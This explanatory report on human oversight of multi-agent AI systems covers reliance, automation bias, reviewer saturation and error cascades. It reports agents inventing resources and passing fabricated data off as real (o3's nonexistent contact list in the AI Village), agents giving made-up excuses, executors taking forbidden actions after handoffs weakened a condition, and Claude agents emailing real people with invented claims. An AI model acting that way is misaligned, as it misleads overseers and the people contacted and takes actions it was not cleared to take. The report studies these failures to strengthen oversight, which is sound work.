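Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether a group of AI agents can put social pressure on people. They randomly assigned adults to talk with one, three or five agents about whether public roads should be open to self-driving cars and whether violent video games promote violence among young people. The paper gives the number of participants as both 93 and 94. The agents took each participant's side on one question and the opposite side on the other. Participants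 knew they were talking to AI. Participants in all three conditions heard the same arguments in the same order, but when there were several agents, the agents took turns presenting them.

Participants rated their opinions on a scale from 1 to 6 before and after the discussions. When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while people who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Song and colleagues don't report a standardised effect size, but dividing this gap by the spread of the individual changes gives about 0.73, which is between the conventional values for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8). Five agents didn't shift opinions significantly more than one agent did. The number of agents made a difference on the question about video games but not on the one about cars.

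When the agents agreed with participants, their opinions became more extreme, moving 0.58 points further from the middle of the scale with five agents, 0.13 with three and 0.25 with one. Only the difference between five agents and three was statistically significant, so the result doesn't establish that a group polarises people more than a single agent does.

A survey then measured informational influence, which is accepting other people's views as evidence, and normative influence, which is agreeing in order to fit in. The number of agents did not significantly affect informational influence, but people felt more pressure to fit in with five agents than with one. The average rating for this pressure on a seven-point scale rose from 3.13 to 3.83 for cars and from 2.92 to 3.72 for video games, still below the midpoint of 4. In written answers, one of the 31 people who faced a single agent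 mentioned pressure, compared with four of 33 who faced three and six of 30 who faced five. One participant wrote that hearing that the other agents all agreed "for a split second made me feel like an outsider".

Five agents put more pressure on people than one agent did, but didn't change their opinions significantly more. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted because they felt pushed, but the study didn't measure this resistance.

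The experimenters wrote the arguments and gave every agent in a group the same opinion, so the results don't show how often real agents agree or how often they are right when they do. The agents in the larger groups also praised one another's points, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of their number from that of their apparent solidarity. Neither question the agents discussed has an agreed answer, so participants who moved towards the agents' opinion weren't necessarily mistaken.

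Some of the numbers should also be read with caution. The five-agent group was about seven years younger on average than the others, and its younger members tended to report more pressure. The paper gives identical averages for pressure from agreeing and disagreeing agents, which doesn't match its averages for the two questions, so one set is probably a copying error. Song and colleagues list trust among the impressions they measured but report no result for it.

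### How to measure over-reliance and under-reliance

A questionnaire can measure trust as an attitude, for example by asking people how much they trust an agent's answers, but their replies may reflect more than the software. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who develop AI systems and seven who are affected by decisions made with them, and found that trust in the AI depended strongly on trust in the people around it. A customer like Laura might therefore report high trust in an insurer's AI agents because she has always found its staff helpful.

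Researchers can also observe behaviour, either by counting how often people follow advice or by measuring how far they move towards it. Someone who first estimates a repair at AUD 200, sees an agent's estimate of AUD 300 and settles on AUD 260 has moved 60% of the way.

None of these measures shows whether the trust is justified. Judging that requires knowing the right answers and, preferably, what people thought before they saw the advice. Suppose a claims reviewer decides whether to pay or refuse each claim, then sees the agents' recommendation and can change the decision. The table covers 100 claims on which the reviewer and the agents initially disagreed.

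| | Reviewer follows the agents | Reviewer rejects their advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agents right (80 claims) | 72 | 8 |
| Agents wrong (20 claims) | 15 | 5 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the reviewer follows, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Under-reliance is the share of right advice that the reviewer rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The reviewer follows the agents on 87 claims and makes 77 correct decisions. Following them every time would have produced 80, so this reviewer's judgement made the results slightly worse.

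A second reviewer might follow 76 of the 80 correct recommendations and only four of the 20 wrong ones. This reviewer would follow the agents on fewer claims than the first, 80 in total, but make 92 correct decisions. A trust score based on how often people follow advice would rank the first reviewer higher. A high score can therefore be a bad sign, especially if it stays high when the agents get worse.

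Matching trust to reliability doesn't always improve decisions, however. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) explains that it makes no difference when the person and the machine perform well and badly on the same cases. When one is wrong, the other is too, so switching between them only replaces one wrong answer with another.

### When a unanimous panel is wrong

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, applied this kind of measurement to groups of AI advisers whose agreement wasn't staged. In their main study, 260 people in Japan each judged 50 cases of one type, predicting whether an American earned more than $50,000, a defendant would reoffend, or someone would want a second date. They answered alone, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o. Each adviser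 was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, but they got different cases wrong.

With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income and from a median of 64% to 68% for dating. It did not change significantly for reoffending, and five advisers did not improve it further on any task.

Unanimity had a much larger effect on whether people stuck to a correct answer. In the income task, people who were initially right and faced a wrong panel of three gave up their answer 40% of the time if the panel was split and 79% of the time if it was unanimous. This over-reliance also rose from 25% to 58% in the reoffending task and from 35% to 68% in the dating task.

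Still, following a unanimous panel was usually a sensible choice. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%, so when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree. A reviewer who sees only the votes can't tell these situations apart, and agents that share a model or influence one another may be closer to the second situation.

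Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing reviewers the minority view. In tasks about reoffending and dating, a single dissenter among five advisers made people less likely to follow the majority. More disagreement didn't always help, since people's accuracy didn't improve significantly when the panel split three to two.

These results differ from those of Song and colleagues, whose participants didn't treat agreement among agents as stronger evidence. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, some participants wrote that the majority seemed more likely to be correct. The tasks may explain the difference, because a second opinion is more useful for predicting someone's income than for settling a question of values.

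### Automation bias, fatigue and saturation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. A person who approves agents' work is at risk of this bias all day, and usually sees the work before forming an opinion of their own.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people who used an AI agent to write short Python programs. Each person completed six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 usable cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

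In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but often the extra check couldn't have revealed the defect. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise it.

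Fatigue makes careful checks less likely. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so a long run of approvals may reflect habit more than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Human review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative; for example, it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

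Even a tireless reviewer runs out of time. Oversight saturation occurs when agents act faster than people can review their actions. Suppose a group of agents makes 120 decisions an hour and a proper review takes four minutes. One person can then examine 15 decisions an hour, or 12.5%. In general:

share examined = (60 × number of reviewers) / (decisions per hour × minutes per review)

Properly examining all 120 decisions would take eight reviewers. If the operator has one person approve them all, that person gets 30 seconds for each, an eighth of the time needed. The log will still record human approval for every decision. If the agents double their speed, the share that one person can properly examine falls to 6.25%.

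Reviewers also miss errors in the decisions they examine. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, the agents make about 19 errors in an eight-hour day. A reviewer who properly examines a random 12.5% of decisions will see two or three of those errors. At the 39% success rate from the programming experiment, that reviewer would correct about one. The rate for insurance claims could be quite different, but the calculation shows why an operator needs to know both what share of decisions people review and what share of the errors in those decisions they catch.

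Operators can save time by sending people only the doubtful cases, if the system can identify them. The number of reviewers a system needs doesn't depend on its accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 120 decisions an hour and four minutes per review, the first would need a little over three reviewers and the second a little over two.

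### Testing the reviewers

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that tests of oversight should measure what reviewers detect, how well and how quickly they intervene, their mental workload and whether the system recovers. The presence of an approval button does not establish any of these. Few studies have run such tests with AI agents, and those few are small. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on human oversight of AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual.

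The most direct way to test a reviewer is to plant known errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did. The result depends heavily on which errors the tester chooses. Participants in that study fixed 75% of the defects in the billing program but only 8% of those in another. Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The operator also has to stop planted errors from taking effect if the reviewer approves them.

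Planting errors may itself change how people review. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. This might reflect better checking, practice or suspicion. One participant said the first results suggested there was a trap. Visible failures may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly attention fades.

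Approval times are easier to collect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A five-second approval of a complicated claim is a reason to investigate, but a slow approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful. Clicks or keystrokes would be a worse measure of care, because participants who fixed the defects spent a larger share of their time not typing.

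The override rate, the share of agents' decisions that reviewers reject or change, is hard to interpret by itself. If agents are wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who rejects 2% of their decisions might be catching every error or rejecting only good decisions. A rate near zero could mean that the agents rarely make mistakes or that the reviewer is not paying attention. Planting known errors among the decisions helps to distinguish these cases, as does a second, independent review of a sample of the approved and rejected decisions.

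An operator can also ask reviewers to reconstruct how the agents reached a decision. For Laura's claim, a reviewer might have to say which weather record the agents used, what showed that the storm caused the power cut and what evidence would have changed the result. Neither *Looks Fine to Me* nor the closest other paper, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), tested this directly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* asked people whether an agent's finished answer was correct and why, in three studies that each had 12 employees of a large technology company.

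The results suggest that a good account of the agent's steps isn't enough to judge an answer by. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the last study, a new display listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, which the researchers didn't consider a meaningful improvement. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the old one. A reconstruction test should therefore also require people to identify what nobody has checked.

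These tests apply most easily to finished work that an operator can still correct. Once an agent has sent an irreversible payment, a reviewer can only acknowledge it. For such payments, the operator needs to test whether people notice problems while the agents are running and can stop them before the money leaves.

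## An invented contact list and how errors spread between agents

Noticing a mistake while agents are still working doesn't always stop it. In June 2025, four agents in an experiment called the AI Village spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs the Village to see how agents handle long, open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, an email account and a memory that it writes itself, and all the agents share files and a group chat. At the time, the four agents were o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. They ran for two hours each weekday, and visitors could write in the chat. The agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

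### Four days of searching

According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 had already invented a budget and a phone during its search for a venue. It then mentioned a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the list and saved an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" after the story's title. All four agents then tried to recover the missing names. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same but added three venues, and o3 eventually included some local media outlets.

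AI Digest's day-by-day log, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, includes the operator's messages. On 19 May a team member who signs as Adam told another agent, o4-mini, that it was making things up and would confuse its fellow agents. On 10 June he told the group to stop looking for venues and pick a public park. On 13 June he told them that no sign-up responses had gone missing and that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory".

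The search's start date is uncertain. The log's summary, written by a language model, mentions the list under 3 June, but the recap places its invention after the agents had settled on a park. The recap's order fits better, since four working days from 10 June end on 13 June, the day of Adam's message. Four two-hour sessions also roughly match Tekofsky's estimate in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the search took every agent more than eight hours.

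On 16 June, Opus opened the sign-up form and found eight real responses. Two days later, 23 people came to the event. AI Digest removed o3 from the Village at the end of November, after what Tekofsky describes as months of spreading invented information.

The Village ran only one copy of each model and had no control group, so Tekofsky presents it only as proof that such behaviour can happen. Newer models did better. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources.

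### Why the agents kept looking

When o3 first mentioned the list, Sonnet could have searched for it and reported that it found nothing. Instead, it created the file, which made that conclusion harder to reach. An agent that searched afterwards would find a file with the right name and the right number in it, and could assume the file was empty because its data had been lost, even if the agent had never read o3's message. In their analysis of the episode, Reid and colleagues conclude that the agents treated the file's existence as proof that the list was real.

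The agents' memories had a similar effect. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that agents in the Village can check their action logs within a session, but that after enough rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left. "o3 mentioned a list that nobody has seen" can become "we have a list of 93 people". Even o3 may have lost track of where the list came from. Tekofsky reports that o3 often generated placeholder data when it couldn't find real data, and later treated the placeholders as real.

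The other agents also rarely refused o3's requests. AI Digest's *o3*, a profile of the agent, reports that they agreed to 96% of 192 requests and carried out 71%. o3 agreed to all 51 requests it received. Tekofsky blames this readiness to agree for spreading the false belief. But most of the requests may have been reasonable, so the percentages don't show how often an agent should have refused.

The corrections reached the agents through a chat in which visitors also asked them to look at cat pictures and send emails about budgies. An agent had little reason to trust a stranger's denial over its own memory and a file it could see. Timing may also have mattered. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) tested agents under conflicting rules, such as always helping a customer but never giving out billing data without a passcode. The agents invented excuses such as system timeouts. Giving them the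 correct data early on stopped this, but after several invented replies they ignored it. The Village agents didn't have conflicting rules, so the experiment only suggests why late corrections failed.

Some true information never spread. Gemini made illustrations for the story and emailed one to every agent, but the others ignored it. AI Digest doesn't know why the group ignored the illustration but kept the invented contact list.

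### What handoffs leave out

The contact list was false from the start, but a correct finding can also lose its effect as agents pass it on. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In one task, an agent has to send a document to a vendor before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewing agent that can see all the facts notices the problem. A second step then writes a handoff for an executor, an agent that chooses the next action without seeing the full policy. In one example, the handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing but tries to send the document anyway.

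The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations, and the reviewer had correctly identified the problem in all of them. The executor never chose a forbidden action when the handoff passed on the finding unchanged, but did so in 60.8% of runs when the handoff left the open condition for someone else to settle. Summarising over several steps weakened the condition in 97.2% of handoffs and led to forbidden actions in 31.9% of runs.

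An operator who checks only final results can miss this loss. In a separate comparison with 48 runs per method, light summarising weakened the condition in 25% of handoffs but caused no forbidden actions. With an ordinary handoff, the condition lost its force every time, and 54.2% of runs ended in a forbidden action.

The experiment shows what can happen when an agent relies on a handoff that has turned a requirement into a caveat, but its rates don't measure how often the problem would occur in real offices. Sun and colleagues chose kinds of handoff that might weaken a condition, and their standard instructions let the executor proceed when the handoff contained only a caveat.

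Uncertainty can be lost in the same way when one agent hands its result to another. Suppose the weather agent in Laura's insurance claim is 70% sure that the storm cut the power to her street, but tells the next agent only that it did. If the later agents are 95% sure of everything else, the final summary may express 95% confidence. The claim is valid only if the weather finding and the rest are both right, so if they are independent, the correct figure is 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%.

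*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real example in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied any substantial evidence. In another team, members criticised one another's answers, and a correct minority view disappeared. In a third, agents had to reach a consensus and stayed close to the midpoint of their estimates. These are single cases, so they illustrate how a team's structure can shape its errors but don't show how often each structure fails.

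Passing on the 70% would correct the calculation, but language models often misstate their confidence, so the handoff should also give the reason for the doubt. Another agent could then check whether the power company had planned maintenance on Laura's street.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If each step in a chain is right 95% of the time, instead of the 98% assumed earlier for an insurance claim, five steps are all right in 77% of cases and ten steps in 60%. If a check after each step catches and corrects half the errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and five steps are all right 88% of the time. In general:

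share of runs with no remaining error = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

Here e is the error rate of each step, c is the share of errors that the check corrects, and n is the number of steps.

| Steps | No checks | Half of errors corrected | 90% of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 90% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. In practice, agents often share a model, a prompt or a source, and so fail on the same cases. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

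Shared errors can make a chain of agents more reliable. If five agents each fail on 5% of cases, 77% of runs are right when their errors are independent, compared with 95% when they all fail on the same cases. But a checker that makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks won't catch them, so the check adds nothing.

The formula also assumes that each run starts from scratch, but the Village agents began each day with the memory they had written the day before. Once the list was in that memory, an agent could search its mailbox and the shared files without error and still waste the session. The formula doesn't measure harm either, since it counts a wrong address in a contact list and a contact list that doesn't exist as one error each.

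### Evidence from other systems

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with six expert annotators to study seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems, using more than 200 tasks. They compiled a dataset of 1,642 traces, which are records of what the agents did and wrote, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and missing or inadequate checks of the result.

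According to Reid and colleagues, the second group makes up roughly a third of failures. It includes cases where agents drift away from the task, withhold information, act against their own reasoning or guess when they should ask. Sonnet's empty file is an example of guessing, since Sonnet could have asked o3 where the list was.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies in more detail how communication breaks down over several rounds of discussion. It allows a failed run to have several causes, which suits the Village, where an invention, a misread instruction and the agents' memories all contributed. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so an operator can't tell from it how often the same faults occur in runs that end well, and therefore how many false alarms a monitor based on them would raise.

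In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) traced errors from one agent to the next. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered the question after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviewed both. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions from three sets: AGIEval (school and university entrance exams), PythonIO (programming) and LogiQA (logic).

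The table shows how often the first and last answers were wrong when all three agents used the same model. The planner figures are averages over all teams in which that model was the planner.

| Model in all three roles | AGIEval: planner → final | PythonIO: planner → final | LogiQA: planner → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% → 22.8% | 11.0% → 11.0% | 28.6% → 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13.4% → 10.3% | 3.9% → 2.4% | 22.0% → 20.5% |
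| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% → 6.5% | 0.8% → 0.8% | 15.2% → 14.8% |

Adding two more copies of GPT-4o did not improve results on programming and logic overall, as would be expected if the copies made the same errors. Mixing models helped more. The error rate on LogiQA fell from 28.6% to 19.4% with GPT-4o as planner, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic. But Gemini alone got only 15.6% of the same questions wrong. The weaker models' answers may have made it less accurate, although its instructions also differed between the two tests.

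Reid and colleagues cite this study as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. That is true of LogiQA, where the final answers across all eight teams contained about 10% fewer errors than the planners' answers. On AGIEval and PythonIO, they contained about 40% fewer. Barrak's repair rates, between 1.3% and 10.0%, look lower because they appear to be percentages of all AGIEval questions, including those the previous agent got right.

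Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure. The method favours this conclusion because it traces the error to the planner whenever all three agents are wrong. But all three could get a hard question wrong even if none of them saw another's answer.

### Structured handoffs

A structured handoff replaces free text with a form, as in the flight-booking example. Barrak compared pipelines with and without one. Accuracy rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, fell slightly in five and stayed the same in two. The average gain was 17.3 percentage points on PythonIO, 4.4 on AGIEval and 1.6 on LogiQA. Three copies of Claude gained the most, rising from 61.4% to 97.6% on PythonIO. The structured version also gave the agents distinct roles and let the critic see both earlier answers, so the form may not account for all of the gain.

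However, the structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the typical delay rose from about 2 seconds to between 20 and 25 seconds in the heavier settings. Three copies of Gemini with structured handoffs scored 93.5% on AGIEval, against 92.4% for Gemini alone. For questions like these, an operator with access to a strong model gains little by using three agents.

To test which fields matter, Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of which had weakened the original condition, and added an instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person who could settle it and a safe alternative. Across 128 runs, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Leaving out the instruction to stop raised them to 7.0%, while leaving out any one of the other fields made no difference. In a related test, naming only the unmet condition still left forbidden actions at 73.4%. The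 handoff mainly needed to state what the condition required of the executor.

Telling the executor to check its authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%. This protects the immediate decision but leaves the handoff unchanged, so the next agent to read it would still find a requirement described as a caveat.

A form works better if software enforces it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gave agents projects in which some steps had to wait for others and some had been cancelled. When the record of the project was only text, both open models in the study failed to follow it correctly at every project size. Software that blocked steps that broke the rules worked equally well whatever the model's ability, but its results were only as good as the record it enforced. In the Village, a rule that the mailing list must contain at least one address would have rejected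 Sonnet's file, whose name would have been enough to satisfy a form that only required the field to be filled in.

Cemri and colleagues also doubt that standard message formats are enough, because agents often fail to work out what their partners know or need.

### Recording where a file came from

Provenance is a record of who created a file, when and on what evidence. Reid and colleagues recommend attaching this record to every shared file and telling agents to give verified material more weight than generated material. Sonnet's file would then have carried a note that Sonnet had created it at o3's request and that it had no source and no entries. An agent that found the file could have traced the claim back to o3 and asked for the original.

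The same record would have to cover the agents' memories, since the claim could spread through them without the file. It would also be unreliable if agents filled it in themselves, because an agent that reports fingerprints of missing files, as o3 did according to the log's summary, could also invent a source. Software can record the creator, the time and the number of entries automatically, but it can't easily check whether the evidence supports the contents. Placeholder data is easier to handle because the agent that generates it can label it as fake immediately, before a summary leaves that out.

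### Checking against the goal

Cemri and colleagues report that checking the final result against the overall task raised success by 15.6%, while describing each agent's role more clearly raised it by 9.4%. A goal check doesn't need to find the original error. In the Village, the goal depended on how many people would come, and a daily count of confirmed guests would have led the agents to check the sign-up form, where they might have noticed the first real responses instead of spending their time on invented ones.

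The check has to use evidence from outside the group. Comparing the plan with the shared files would not have exposed the error, because the mailing list appeared in both. In long projects, the check also has to cover intermediate results, since a check on the day of the event would have come after the four days were lost.

### Different models and restored states

Reid and colleagues suggest using models from different companies so that the agents don't share blind spots. The Village already did this, and the error still spread from OpenAI's o3 to two of Anthropic's models and one of Google's. Diversity helps most when each agent examines the evidence independently. Here the other agents started from o3's claim and didn't reject it, despite their different training. Reid and colleagues accept that a mix of models can weaken a cascade without preventing it.

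Once an error has spread, the operator can restore the system to an earlier state, which is called rollback. For the contact list, this would have meant deleting the file and resetting all four agents' memories to a point before o3 mentioned the list. Correcting one agent wouldn't have been enough, because the others could have reintroduced the list. Removing o3 wouldn't have cleared the other agents' memories either, and AI Digest lets retired agents return with their memories intact.

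Rollback also requires the operator to know when the error entered the system, and finding the agent at fault is difficult. HIVEMIND's *Trustworthy AI is becoming harder to define* (2026) reports on a review of eight multi-agent systems for writing software. The reviewers found that the systems largely lacked support for diagnosing failures, and that most safeguards concerned code quality rather than the system's ability to recover. Such a system may keep copies of its earlier states but offer no way to tell which are sound.

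Actions outside the system are harder to reverse. Later in 2025, Claude agents in the Village tried to send about 300 emails, most containing invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Tekofsky reports that dozens reached real addresses. Restoring the agents' memories could not have undone those emails. AI Digest then told the agents not to send unsolicited messages to people.

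## False consensus and collective bias in groups of models

In the AI Village, one agent's invention spread to the others. A group of agents can also settle on a preference that none of its members showed when tested alone, even if no agent makes a mistake. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) demonstrated this with a letter-choosing game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025.

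### The naming game

The game usually has 24 agents, all running on the same language model. In each interaction, software picks two of them at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. The names are mostly single letters, such as Q and M. If the choices match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. An agent remembers only its last five interactions. Its instructions don't mention a larger population, so it has no reason to seek agreement with any agent except its current partner. The software shuffles the list every time so that no name is favoured by its position.

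Ashery and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ten letters to choose from, every population ended up using a single letter. This took about 15 rounds, but longer with Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents and populations choosing from the whole alphabet also reached agreement.

Any letter would have worked equally well, so each should have won about equally often, but some won far more often than others. The clearest evidence comes from games with only two letters, Q and M.

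| Model | Single agents with no memory that chose M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the figures for single agents differs significantly from 50%. Single Llama 3 agents chose Q slightly more often than M, yet all 40 Llama 3 populations settled on M. The result for Claude is weaker, since a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven about 8% of the time. The strength of the effect also depended on the names. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24 of 40, which could easily be chance.

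### Where the preference came from

To find the source of the preference, Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 responded to different memories. An agent almost always repeated its letter after one successful match and almost always switched to its partner's letter after one failure. This pattern was the same for Q and M, and agents still chose M only 48.7% of the time in the second interaction.

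The difference appeared in the third interaction. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Over the most likely histories, the share choosing M rose to 56%. Agents then met M more often, succeeded with it more often and kept using it.

The finding that single agents were unbiased therefore applies to agents with an empty memory. Each copy of the model already tended to favour M, but only after certain histories. A tester could have found this tendency by giving one agent invented histories, without running a population, but would have needed to know which histories mattered, since anyone who predicted the winner from the second interaction would have picked Q.

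Training a model to follow instructions doesn't seem to cause this bias. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training at first chose almost evenly between two random strings of characters, picking one 50.6% of the time, but by the second interaction it picked that string 63% of the time.

The game is much simpler than office work. Choosing M harms nobody, the agents earn points for agreeing, and every population consists of copies of one model. Ashery and colleagues leave conventions about gender or race to future research.

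### Overturning a convention

The same study tested how many stubborn agents it takes to change an established convention. All agents started with memories of using the same letter. The researchers then introduced a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
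| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. With Llama 3, one committed agent out of 48 was enough to replace Q with M, although this figure comes from only three runs with a shorter memory. Llama 2 needed 16 committed agents out of 24, which is a majority. Laboratory experiments with people support a threshold of about 25% committed participants.

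In this game, the number of faulty or hijacked agents a group could tolerate depended on the model and on which convention the group already held. An operator who tested only the switch from one convention to another could therefore badly overestimate the group's resistance to the reverse switch.

### What a vote adds

The goal of the naming game was for agents to agree. When several agents vote on an insurance claim, their agreement is supposed to be evidence that the answer is right, and how strong that evidence is depends on how the agents came to agree.

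Suppose five agents vote to pay or refuse a claim, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Suppose instead that in 60% of cases all five share one answer, which is right 80% of the time, and that they judge the other 40% independently. The majority is then right in 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.94 of cases, or about 86%. If they always share one answer, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

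Adding agents doesn't solve this. Even if a very large panel were always right in the independent cases, its accuracy would be 88% (0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 1).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar real models' errors are. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, which is the figure Reid and colleagues cite. Guessing at random among the wrong options would have produced 33%. On a second set with more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

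This 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the voting example assumes that five agents share an answer, right or wrong, in 60% of all cases. Two models that are each right 80% of the time and fail independently are both wrong on 4% of questions. If they give the same answer on 60% of those questions, they share a wrong answer on 2.4% of all questions. If they always fail on the same questions, the same rate of agreement means they share a wrong answer on 12%. The finding is compatible with both scenarios. When the only options are to pay or refuse, two agents that are both wrong must have given the same answer, so the measure gives no information. An operator has to measure how often the agents fail on the same cases.

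Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Part of the similarity may come from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others.

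When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote often produced a wrong answer because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An operator who doesn't know in advance which model is best might still gain from voting.

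### Conformity between agents

Agents in the voting example give the same answers without communicating. When agents can read one another's answers, they may also conform, changing an answer to match their peers. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested this in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* with 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly about reasoning. Each model first answered alone, then answered again after reading answers that the researchers had written and attributed to six other agents.

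In one version, all six gave the same wrong answer. In another, they answered several earlier questions correctly and the last one wrongly. In a third, they did the reverse. The model received no feedback on whether its own answers were right. The table shows how often it gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly alone.

| Model | Wrong peers, no history | Wrong peers, previously right | Right peers, previously wrong |
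|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
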